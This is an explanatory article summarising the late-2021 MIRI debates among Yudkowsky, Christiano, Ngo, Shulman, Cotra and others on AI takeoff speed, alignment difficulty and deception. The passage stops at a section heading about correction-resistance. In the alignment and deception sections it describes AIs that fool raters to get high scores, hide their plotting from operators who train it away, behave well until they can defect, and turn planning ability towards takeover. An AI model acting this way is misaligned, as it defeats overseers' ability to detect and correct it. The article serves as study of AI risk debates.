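# The late-2021 MIRI conversations and whether views on AI risk come bundled

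## What were the 2021 MIRI conversations, and which three questions are at issue?

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of written debates about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Between September and November 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued in online chat rooms with researchers from other organisations. MIRI then published the logs with few changes. The researchers mostly argued about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do about as wide a range of tasks as a human, and whether it would lead to catastrophe. They also argued at length about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are.

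People who follow this field often sort its members into pessimists and optimists, as though views on three questions went together: how suddenly AI will advance, how hard it is to align, and whether it will deceive us. Readers can check that assumption against the logs, which contain several well-informed people's views on all three questions from the same few months, mostly in their own words.

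### Who took part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, spoke in nearly every log, and the others mostly spoke to him. Five people argued with him at length: Richard Ngo, who was at OpenAI by the time the logs appeared; Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; and Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, a new nonprofit. The series' Effective Altruism Forum page, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists these affiliations.

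Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of AI safety work, wrote a long document of comments, which Yudkowsky answered nearly point by point. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, moderated the debate with Ngo and wrote notes on it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the series, posted it as *2021 MIRI Conversations*, and joined in some of the arguments. Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, had much smaller parts. Both commented in the last exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and Karnofsky also wrote a separate essay in reply to one of Yudkowsky's.

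Some participants spent much of their time explaining other people's views. Cotra repeatedly told Yudkowsky what "Paul's view would say" in her second log with Christiano and Yudkowsky, and Soares wrote whole paragraphs in the voice of what he called his "Richard-model" and his "Eliezer-model". These passages are not statements of Cotra's or Soares's own opinions, so the logs contain less of either person's own views than the word count suggests.

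### How the debates worked

MIRI set up several private Discord channels for the conversations. The first log, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, opens with a note on how it was edited. The editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, links and figures, and left out nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred to stay anonymous. They also moved some messages to make the thread easier to follow, marking the moves with extra timestamps. MIRI fairly calls the result "deliberately highly unedited and raw", since it keeps the false starts and misunderstandings.

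The opening session, on 5 September, ran for about three and a half hours, with one break during which spectators could post comments. Soares mostly kept time and suggested where the disagreement might lie. Ngo then summarised both sides in a shared Google Doc, and the others commented on particular phrases. Ngo described Yudkowsky as claiming that our alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this turned a warning about present behaviour into an unconditional prediction of failure. Ngo proposed adding "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky accepted. The summary therefore includes some positions in wording that the people who hold them corrected and approved.

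Yudkowsky pointed out a drawback of the format in a note of 6 November. He had wanted to address his guesses about Ngo's sticking point, but Ngo had come with questions, and on rereading Yudkowsky thought he looked as if he were dodging. He also asked readers to report what he said as a reply rather than present it as his "main" idea. There is good reason to treat the other participants' replies the same way, because what each person said depended heavily on who was asking and about what.

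Later additions are dated separately. The final log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), stopped with a large question from Shah unanswered. Yudkowsky returned some time later to answer it because he was unhappy to let the series end there.

### The logs in order

MIRI dates each conversation in its index. The table follows the order in which the talks began.

| Dates (2021) | Main speakers | Subject |
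|---|---|---|
| 5–12 Sept | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Whether anyone can align an AI strong enough to prevent later disasters |
| 14 Sept | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Whether Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence yields predictions |
| 14–15 Sept | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" |
| 18–20 Sept | Tallinn, Soares, Yudkowsky | Written comments on the debate so far, including how an AI might hide its plans |
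| 20–21 Sept | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | AI progress compared with earlier technologies |
| 21–22 Sept | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Trend lines, scaling and economic effects |
| 22–24 Sept | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Whether early prototypes have little impact; possible bets |
| 23 Sept – 2 Oct | Open to all | How to forecast technology |
| 25 Sept | Ngo, with comments from others | Ngo's own case on alignment difficulty |
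| 4 Oct | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Shallow and deep cognition |
| 19 Oct | Yudkowsky | Essay against forecasting AGI from biology (Karnofsky replied on 23 Dec) |
| 19 Oct – 27 Nov | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; the evolution of human intelligence |
| 6–14 Nov | Shah, Yudkowsky | Why alignment might generalise less well than ability |

MIRI published the conversations weeks or months after they took place. It posted the first debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) on 22 November and Ngo's (2021) write-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, on 14 December. The last log appeared on MIRI's blog on 2 March 2022, and the series ended with a public question-and-answer session. The early logs were therefore already public while Christiano and Yudkowsky were finishing their final exchange. MIRI had also published a companion piece on 11 November 2021, a chat about AGI from early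 September between Yudkowsky (2021) and a group of invitees. Nearly everyone else in it appears as "Anonymous", so it is of little use for comparing one person's views with another's.

Christiano, Cotra and Shulman talked mostly about the pace of AI progress, and Ngo and Shah mostly about alignment. The longest discussion of an AI concealing its intentions took place in the margins of Tallinn's document. Nobody put the same questions to everyone, so for several participants at least one of the three answers has to come from a passing remark, and Barnes may not have answered all three.

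### The three questions

One question is how continuous takeoff will be. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, or from modest to overwhelming effects on the world. It is continuous if AI's abilities and effects grow along a predictable trend, and discontinuous if they jump well above it. Two technologies that came up when Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky compared AI with older ones illustrate the difference. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but it took decades of investment before aircraft mattered much to travel. Almost overnight, the atomic bomb gave a single aeroplane the power to destroy a city.

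Christiano's 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky criticised passage by passage in the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, contains a more exact test. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At a normal growth rate of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, roughly six times the normal rate, and doubling in one requires 100%. This test measures economic effects, though, and AI's abilities could follow a different curve. In the comments by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky told Tallinn that a long, slow climb in what AI can do is compatible with a very abrupt change in what it does to the economy. Calling takeoff "sudden" or "gradual" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says which curve they mean.

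This dispute was already under way in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it would soon outstrip everybody else, an event they called "foom". The participants in the 2021 conversations refer to that debate repeatedly. Yudkowsky told Ngo that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had turned out to be more general than even he had argued against Hanson. Ngo wrote in his closing comment that he thought differing attitudes to high-level abstractions had hampered both the Hanson debate and his own with Yudkowsky.

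One of the three questions is how hard alignment is, meaning how much skill and effort it takes to reliably get an AI that does what people want, when the AI may be cleverer than the people rating it. Suppose a company trains an AI by rewarding the answers that human raters score highly. The AI may learn to do what the raters want, or it may learn to do whatever gets a high score, which includes fooling the raters when that works better. Both AIs could look equally good in training. Ngo mentioned this second outcome to Yudkowsky as the failure he had most often seen people discuss.

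How hard alignment is depends on which system one has in mind. Ngo granted early in the discussion that aligning "arbitrarily capable AIs" seemed very difficult, but he was not confident that humans would have to face that version of the problem. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI strong enough for a pivotal act, meaning an action, carried out with the help of AI, that stops anyone else from later building AI that destroys the world. Two people could agree on how hard it is to align an AI of any given strength and still disagree about "alignment difficulty" if one of them thinks a weaker AI would be enough.

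One of the three questions is whether capable AI will deceive its overseers. Deceptive cognition is reasoning by an AI aimed at misleading the people who train or oversee it, for example by behaving well only until it can safely stop. In an example Yudkowsky gave Tallinn, some operators notice that their AI is openly plotting against them, so they train it until the plotting disappears. They would see the same good behaviour whether the AI had stopped plotting or had worked out how they react to visible plots and begun hiding them.

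An AI can be misaligned without being deceptive, though the two are easy to confuse. An AI with bad goals and no understanding of its overseers would pursue those goals openly, so people would at least have a chance of stopping it. Someone might think alignment is very hard and still expect a long period of such visible failures.

### Cruxes and bundles

The participants kept looking for cruxes. A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's mind on the question under debate. During the first session, Soares suggested that one crux might be whether systems capable of a pivotal act would, by default, use their outputs to steer the future. Ngo replied that this was a crux for one pivotal act, doing better alignment research, and maybe for some others, but not for all. So whether a belief is a crux depends on the person and the question. A root crux would be a single upstream crux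 that explains disagreement on several questions.

Views on separate questions are bundled when people tend to hold them together, for whatever reason. Everyday labels imply that such bundles exist. Tallinn, for example, wrote of an opposing "camp" that contained Ngo, Christiano and "many others", and Shah summarized the Ngo debate in a January 2022 issue of the *Alignment Newsletter* titled *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"*.

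If each question has one worrying answer and one reassuring answer, there are eight possible combinations. Even if people answered each question by an independent coin toss, about a quarter of them would be worried on all three or reassured on all three, so a few consistent pessimists and optimists are not evidence that views are bundled. The choice of participants could also make views look more bundled than they are in the wider field. If MIRI mostly invited people who disagreed with Yudkowsky about the overall danger, those people would tend to give reassuring answers to all three questions.

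If the views do go together, one possible reason is that one answer implies another. For example, if AI goes from harmless to overwhelming in a few weeks, its developers get little practice on systems that resemble the dangerous one, so alignment looks harder. If this is the reason, we should find participants arguing explicitly from takeoff to alignment, or from alignment to deception. Someone who changes their mind about takeoff should then revise their view of alignment, and someone who rejects the inference should be comfortable combining a gradual takeoff with very hard alignment.

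Alternatively, all three answers might follow from a shared deeper belief and have little direct connection to each other. One candidate is Yudkowsky's early claim to Ngo that doing mathematics and taking over the world draw on many of the same deep patterns of problem-solving. An AI that acquired those patterns might gain many abilities at once, pursue goals that nobody meant to give it, and be able to plan around its overseers. If a belief like this explains the three answers, conversations that start from different questions should keep getting stuck on the same disagreement. Evidence about takeoff should also change a person's view of alignment only if it bears on the deeper belief.

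The remaining possibility is that people adopt the views of their colleagues. If so, people with the same employer should give similar answers, and they should have weaker reasons on the questions furthest from their own work. This is the hardest explanation to test with chat logs, because people in a debate give arguments and rarely say they believe something because their colleagues do. Agreement among colleagues would not settle it, since someone who already thinks alignment is extremely hard has an obvious reason to work at MIRI. Stronger evidence would be a participant who shares their colleagues' answers to all three questions but can defend only one of them when pressed.

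## How sudden did each participant expect AI progress to be?

When Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds" in February 2018, he said he did not really understand why so many people in AI safety expected a fast takeoff. He listed and answered the arguments he had heard for one, and asked believers to point out any he had missed. Yudkowsky replied at Ngo's request on 14 September 2021, in a running commentary on Discord. The essay plainly exasperated him. Christiano joined him that evening, and they argued for more than a week, with Cotra and Shulman taking part.

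Some of the confusion came from the word "takeoff", which can mean a jump in AI's abilities, a jump in its economic effects, or the speed of events after AI reaches human level. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about the first two and much less about the third.

### The doubling test

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. The test, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, also requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. An economy that doubles in n years at a steady rate grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year, so doublings in eight, four, two and one years correspond to annual growth of about 9%, 19%, 41% and 100%. The test is therefore whether growth passes through the middle rates or skips them. Christiano described a fast takeoff as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping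 at 30%.

A takeoff can pass this test and still be extremely fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a worked example. Suppose AI can replace people at any job, its output triples every year, and human output is about 1 unit. Over four years, AI output grows from 1/81 of a unit to 1 unit, so the total rises from about 1 unit to 2. If human output also grows slightly, this is a complete four-year doubling. In the fifth year, AI output reaches 3 units and the total reaches 4, which is the first one-year doubling. The takeoff counts as slow, although AI went from about 1% of human output to 300% in five years.

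In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called takeoffs that last decades or centuries "slow" and those that last months or years "moderate". Most of what Christiano described would be moderate on that scale. Hanson's position was much closer to Bostrom's "slow". Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolution, with each invention giving people a starting point for the next. Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano's essay seemed to come from "the same hostile universe" as Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. Christiano and Hanson share a style of argument, but they expected very different speeds.

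Cotra used a similar threshold. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, she defined transformative AI in a draft report as AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year. At those rates, output doubles in 2.6 to 3.8 years.

### Would the economy show it coming?

Yudkowsky did not expect a four-year doubling. In his main forecast, growth stays at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He based this more on how governments behave than on AI. He argued that rich countries could already grow much faster by admitting more migrants and building more houses, but choose not to. People can design a vaccine in a day and then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that could design one in an hour would change little. According to MIRI's index, he also predicted in his 14 September conversation with Ngo that governments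 would neither prepare for AI nor deal competently with its effects.

Shulman rejected this. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), he went through the American economy sector by sector, looking for places where regulators would not block the use of AI. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, the law already permits robotic factories, and a company can build its next factory wherever the rules are friendliest. Hardly anyone regulates how firms write software. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could relay a machine's advice. Shulman thought that large numbers of very capable chatbots would be enough to more than double GDP.

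Yudkowsky compared this to a recipe that lists the cheerful ingredients but leaves out "how many teaspoons of disaster to add". He said he had tried the same reasoning on early 2020, and it wrongly predicted that somebody would rush to build mRNA vaccine factories well before American approval. Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals are in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy. He added that historical growth figures already reflect a normal rate of stupidity, so AI could still be enormous after the usual discount for it.

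Shulman seems to have the stronger argument here. Yudkowsky's examples came mostly from housing, medicine and migration. Explosive growth would begin with chips, data centres, solar panels and the factories that make them, and as Christiano pointed out, no one expects it to begin in the areas Yudkowsky cited. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, saying that a rise of only 10% in world output would start to look to him like part of a foom if it came from a quadrupling of chip production.

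Economic output may also be the wrong thing to watch. In the discussion under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one writer picks 1700 as the first date when an observer would have noticed growth "blowing up", and argues that the point of no return had already passed by then. Someone who waits for a four-year doubling of output could likewise notice AI's effects only after the point of no return.

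### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano expected AI progress to be continuous, largely because companies would profit from each intermediate step. He argued that if spending some amount would produce an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have spent half as much on an AI able to transform the world but not take it over, and made huge profits in those six months. Because many firms reason this way, they take the cheap improvements as soon as they find them, which leaves small ones for whoever comes next. He expected "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, and much faster programming well before anything dramatic.

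He applied the same reasoning to AI research. At some point people working with AI make progress twice as fast as people working alone. AI takes the lead at roughly the moment when its own contribution matches theirs, so there is no reason for it to be wildly faster that day. He sketched successive doublings of AI output that take a year each for a while, then six months once AI is in charge, then three. If every doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the remaining ones fit into a single year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. The curve goes vertical without ability ever jumping. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* likewise treats progress as discontinuous only if it switches to a new mode of growth, and notes that growth within a single mode can be very fast.

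Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if investment jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. A reader who collected odds in the public comments listed his as 70% for a soft takeoff and 30% for a hard one.

Christiano also estimated that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chips and data centres, would cost around $10 trillion. Yudkowsky said that once single projects passed about $50 billion, the world would begin to look a little more like the one Christiano expected, and that at $10 trillion the evidence would favour Christiano by perhaps twenty to one.

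### Thresholds

Yudkowsky agreed that a weaker AI would come before a stronger one, but not that it would come years before, or that an AI with 95% of the necessary technology would have close to 95% of the effect. When Christiano wrote that AI mediocre at improving itself would precede AI that is great at it, Yudkowsky answered that "before" might mean five days.

He compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron that splits an atom can set off further splits. The outcome depends on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If that number is 0.999, the neutron count falls to less than 1/20,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations. In a pile of almost identical design where the number is 1.001, the count grows to about 22,000 times its starting value. Likewise, an AI's improvements would die out if each led to slightly less than one further improvement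 of the same size, and multiply if each led to slightly more than one.

Christiano preferred to ask how long a given AI would take to foom by itself. He guessed that this time roughly halves each year, so it would follow a smooth curve, and early systems could foom but too slowly for it to be useful. Thirty years of halving would shorten the time by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion, but Yudkowsky doubted that GPT-3 would foom even if it had that many times longer. Christiano agreed about GPT-3 itself, because it would just keep producing web pages.

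Cotra then suggested that both men expected the time to fall from infinity to some finite number, with Yudkowsky expecting a small number and Christiano a large one that would keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the important disagreement. Cotra's framing is a good one because it does not require anyone to deny that technology builds on earlier technology.

### Aircraft, bombs and Go

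A weaker version might also fail to come years earlier because nobody is looking in the right place. Yudkowsky borrowed an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who says that innovators need to believe in "secrets", things people could find out but few yet know. Yudkowsky said Christiano's argument assumes there are no such secrets about AI, so everyone can see the profitable path and invests in it as early as possible. He thought the real world was full of odd prototypes from the edge of a big field. In 1903, for example, total spending on travel machines was vast, but hardly any of it went to the Wright brothers.

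Christiano replied that the Wright Flyer had to get much better before it mattered, and that this was why so few people were working on it. In the open log on technology forecasting, Bensinger asked whether he meant that people could have foreseen how little the first aeroplane would earn its inventors, and so had little reason to race them. Cotra said Christiano's view would predict that the first flight was not a jump in cost per mile travelled, which many people were trying to reduce, though it was certainly a jump in height flown, which almost nobody was trying to increase.

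Both men may therefore be right about the Flyer, because Yudkowsky was talking about what a machine could do and Christiano about measures that many people were paying to improve. For the example to support his view of AGI, Christiano needs the industry to be already paying to improve the ability that matters most, while Yudkowsky needs that ability to be one the industry isn't paying to improve.

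Christiano took the atomic bomb more seriously than any other counterexample and called it the outer limit of what looked plausible. But the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. Shulman added that the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade.

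Go was the example closest to AI. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero was far stronger. Yudkowsky thought this should have shocked people who reason from trends. During the conversation, Christiano calculated how far ahead of the trend AlphaZero was. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took five, which put AlphaZero eleven years ahead. Some of the gain came from extra hardware, and games between versions of one program exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. Christiano had first said five years ahead, but he settled on about ten and conceded that ten was "just a lot bigger".

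AlphaGo was a real jump in ability. Christiano attributed the jump to how little had been invested in Go before DeepMind put a large team onto a problem that individual programmers had worked on. He did not expect AGI to be so neglected. Shulman agreed, and said this analysis was a big part of why he had bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee. Yudkowsky had gone along with the superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, who gave AlphaGo a 20% chance. This somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's complaint about trend-followers, though Shulman had also seen AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui before he bet.

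Bensinger raised a more basic doubt. Whether an efficient algorithm for human-level reasoning exists is a fact about computer science, and he didn't see why the history of ship sizes and bridge lengths would be evidence about it. Shulman answered that the history is evidence about how ideas are distributed. When thousands or millions of people contribute, advances have mostly come in pieces small enough to average out, including in computer science. He said a huge algorithmic leap just as AI begins to speed up its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle". Yudkowsky still expected AGI to just happen one day, as the Wright Flyer did, and people to fit it into a smooth story afterwards.

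### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano called the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. The two species have similar brains and shared an ancestor just a few million years ago, but only humans build rockets. If the last AI system before AGI is like a chimpanzee, AI will go from being of little use to transforming the world in a single step.

He answered that evolution selected animals for reproducing, not for being useful, so ability at science could rise sharply as a side effect once it appeared. AI developers aim at usefulness from the start, so he thought the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be nothing like a chimpanzee.

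Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because evolution did not select humans for usefulness either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also design nuclear plants. He concluded that there must be some fairly small change to a brain that brings a great many abilities at once. Whether such a change exists does not depend on what evolution selected for, so AI developers might come across one too. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, by reasoning that things were different for evolution, so anything might happen, so AI progress should be expected to be smooth.

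A week later, Cotra asked Yudkowsky how much his view depended on the human advantage being more than brain size. He said that intelligence would be "less scary" if hominids had simply added more of the same brain matter and become predictably more intelligent. Christiano guessed that brain size, or neuron count, was the main difference. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains are several times heavier than ours, had not built rockets, and why large dinosaurs had not done so first.

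Shulman had looked into this years earlier. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which he thought probably controlled the trunk. The human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's. Primates also pack neurons unusually well. Brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents but only 1.1 in primates, so a tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent's brain about 40 times heavier and a primate's about 13 times heavier. He took this as evidence of better "hardware" rather than better "software", but admitted that the explanations were not fully satisfying.

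Yudkowsky said his model did not require a major new algorithm between chimpanzees and humans. He was much surer that one had appeared somewhere between the dinosaurs and the primates. Cotra asked why, if the crucial innovation came that early, its counterpart in AI should lie in the future. It might instead have been neural networks in the 1960s or the standard method of training them in the 1980s, with nothing left but scaling up. On that reading, the chimpanzee comparison still suggests that greater intelligence brings very large rewards, but it gives much less reason to expect that AI lacks a crucial idea.

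### Would a bigger GPT-3 be enough?

Yudkowsky thought an idea was still missing. He told Christiano that enlarging GPT-3 in the most direct way would not give it the "deep core" it lacked. He thought that to begin to "awaken", a successor would need to differ from GPT-3 more than GPT-3 differed from GPT-1. Christiano expected the same kind of system to reach human level with more layers, small technical fixes and perhaps a different training objective.

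Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn this into a prediction. Christiano listed possible changes to the design, and Yudkowsky graded them large or small. He graded so many as large that, by his standard, Christiano observed, large changes were already happening more than once a year, usually with modest results. Yudkowsky replied that big changes are easy to find, but ones that work are much harder to find. He understandably declined to name the ideas he thought would matter, because he did not want anyone to build the result, but this left other people little to check.

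The dispute over "biological anchors" was partly about the same thing. In her draft report, Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, then projected when somebody could afford it. A later Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds extends her framework and assumes that, with the ideas of 2020, some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI. Yudkowsky's October essay attacked forecasts of this kind.

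Yudkowsky had already given Christiano an example. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations a second, and that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky said Moravec was right about the hardware and wrong about everything that depended on algorithms. Christiano thought Moravec had meant the later date, which was still a reasonable forecast given Yudkowsky's own views. In his reply to the essay, Karnofsky defended biological anchors mainly as a way to put bounds on the date. This disagreement was about when AGI would come. It bears on suddenness only because an idea nobody has had yet could arrive at any time.

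### After human level

Yudkowsky's figures for the last stage are less extreme than "3 seconds" suggests. In his first debate with Ngo, he said that only a few actors would have AGI for three months to two years at best, and that somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act in that time. He expected AI to remain at roughly human level for less than five years. Cotra recalled him saying that the step from subhuman to superhuman might take two hours in the middle of a foom, or a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She noted that a couple of years was basically what Christiano believed; Christiano ruled out two hours.

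Like Christiano, Shulman did not expect big jumps in ability, and he expected a great deal of economic value to "leak out" beforehand. But he also thought that broadly human-level AGI would lead to an intelligence explosion, or the end of the world, in less than a year. Someone who knew only that last opinion would probably have grouped him with Yudkowsky.

| | Jump in AI's ability | Jump in economic effect | Speed around and after human level |
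|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Unlikely where investment is heavy | Unlikely; a four-year doubling probably comes first | About a year per doubling at first, then months |
| Yudkowsky | Likely near the end | Yes; near-normal growth until then | Two hours to a couple of years |
| Shulman | Unlikely | No; large gains come first | Explosion in under a year |
| Cotra | Expected existing trends to allow for new ideas | Expected early gains in lightly regulated industries | Mostly asked the others |

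The three people who favoured continuity did not form that view independently, so their agreement should count for less than three separate judgements would. Yudkowsky asked Shulman how independent his opinions were of Christiano's and Open Philanthropy's, and Cotra joked that Shulman was "the source of all opinions" there. Shulman said he had worked out the material on brains and the economy himself, and that Christiano had heard his points about brains.

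Ngo leaned towards Christiano's view. He told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's early writing on recursive self-improvement relied too much on one powerful abstraction, and that Christiano had fairly strong arguments that AI would progress substantially before self-improvement took over. When Bensinger suggested that the record of past inventions shows how hard the world is to master, Ngo agreed, though less strongly than he thought Christiano would, and added that it also depends on how competitive innovation is.

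It is harder to tell how sudden Soares and Tallinn expected progress to be. In a passage quoted at the start of *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. He thought AI had plausibly come more than half the way in fifty years, before counting a recent "dramatic increase in the rate of progress" and further increases that might follow as AGI seemed within reach. Soares was forecasting acceleration, which Christiano also expected, but he may or may not have expected a jump. Tallinn's view is even less clear, because the remark about abrupt economic change in his document came from Yudkowsky.

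Yudkowsky kept saying that events had surprised people like Christiano, who found this maddening and offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky said he did not know much about the period before the end, and feared they would both consult the same trend line and find nothing to bet on. Shah thought the nature of the disagreement made bets hard to find, since the two men expected much the same things until the transition itself.

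The participants named some signs that would favor one view over the other. Yudkowsky said he would conclude that Christiano's view was right if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could copy itself, including its chips and solar panels. Shulman said that Yudkowsky's view would be right if the performance curves for automated programming or university competition mathematics showed huge kinks caused by one discovery rather than more spending. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view, but declined to predict them for the next three years. He and Christiano eventually agreed on one bet, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

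## How hard did each participant think alignment would be, and why?

Yudkowsky opened his first session with Ngo by saying he thought alignment was "really actually quite extremely difficult", and nobody replied that it was easy. His opponents mostly defended uncertainty, whereas on takeoff Christiano offered a forecast of his own. Ngo felt fairly uncertain over a broad range of difficulties, though he thought the evidence of the past decade pointed towards the easier end. Shah said of most of the cases he discussed that he didn't think they were safe, only that they weren't overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe. Yudkowsky therefore had to defend his confidence as well as his conclusion, which required every step of his argument to be fairly solid.

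### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument came out in pieces, as replies to Ngo's questions, over the two sessions that open the log by Ngo and Yudkowsky. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Soon after the first AGI, many groups will be able to build one, and one of them will destroy the world unless somebody first carries out a pivotal act.
2. Every pivotal act that would work needs an AI that searches powerfully over possible plans.
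3. By default, an AI that can search that well for useful ends can also do it for dangerous ones.
4. Safe exceptions may well exist, but on our current trajectory nobody will find one in time.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to build tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the chips people train AI on. He wasn't proposing this. He had in mind another act that would be easier to align but just as politically unacceptable, so he used the GPU example to convey how much power a pivotal act would take. He thought it would take a very capable AI because people could already carry out any pivotal act that didn't require one, and he knew of no such act.

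Ngo suggested some gentler acts. AI might help governments monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to cooperate without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. It might also produce evidence of the danger that frightened world leaders into slowing down, or do alignment research faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that countries would never agree to monitoring strict enough to work, and that persuading leaders this way amounts to superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst thing to try to align. He thought alignment research was more dangerous than building nanomachines, because an AI doing it has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo said this last point seemed to be a crux for him.

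Ngo never properly contested the need for a pivotal act. He said the framing "builds in doom by default" but agreed to work within it, partly because he felt he had more to offer on cognition than on geopolitics. His willingness to work within the framing is therefore only weak evidence that he agreed with it.

Yudkowsky calls this powerful search "consequentialism", a term he uses in a sense unrelated to the ethical theory. The AI predicts the results of actions it could take, scores those results, and looks for an action whose result scores high. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it produces. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a route to some outcome. He gave the example of a faulty time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but some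 of its outputs would still kill people. For the same reason, he thought an AI that only wrote plans for others to carry out would be little safer.

A long plan works only if its parts don't undo one another. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone pays five apples for an item on Monday, trades the item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps the oranges for four apples, losing an apple for nothing. An agent that ranks everything on a single scale, u, and refuses any trade that lowers u could make all three trades only if u(4 apples) were at least as high as u(5 apples). If it prefers five apples to four, it will refuse at least one of the trades. Yudkowsky calls this consistency coherence. He expected training on hard problems to gradually remove such waste until the AI behaved more or less as though it had one set of preferences, but nothing in this argument implies that they would be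 the preferences its developers intended.

Yudkowsky used driving to explain why he thought an AI capable of useful search would also be capable of dangerous search. An AI trained to drive red cars superbly could also drive blue ones, because steering and braking don't depend on the paint. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. He thought that inventing nanomachines and taking over the world similarly require many of the same abilities.

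The comparison works for cars because we all know what driving involves. Ngo doubted that conquest and science are as alike as driving a blue car and driving a red one, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had never had much luck explaining what the two share. Yudkowsky argued instead that people who don't know the machinery behind two abilities will think them more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance also leads people to lump together abilities they don't understand. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any mind able to see could also hear. Since ignorance can bias people in either direction, the argument does little to support either view.

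Yudkowsky corrected Ngo's summaries when they left out the words "by default". He said his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that people could build even a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5 if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future listing the simple methods that turned out to work. But nobody has that textbook, and simple methods can take a long time to find. Researchers used a function called the sigmoid in neural networks for decades before they understood that a simpler one, the ReLU, worked better. Yudkowsky thought people would have only months or a couple of years after the first AGI, and that a failed attempt would kill them.

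Yudkowsky wrote on 9 September that, on current courses of action, humanity was "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving", barring a miracle. A miracle here means his model turns out to be wrong in a lucky way. For example, an AI might become a brilliant nanoengineer by learning many shallow patterns, without learning enough to notice that people exist. He called this one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could name in advance, but he didn't think it reasonable to plan around any particular one.

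### Why a strong plan would resist correction

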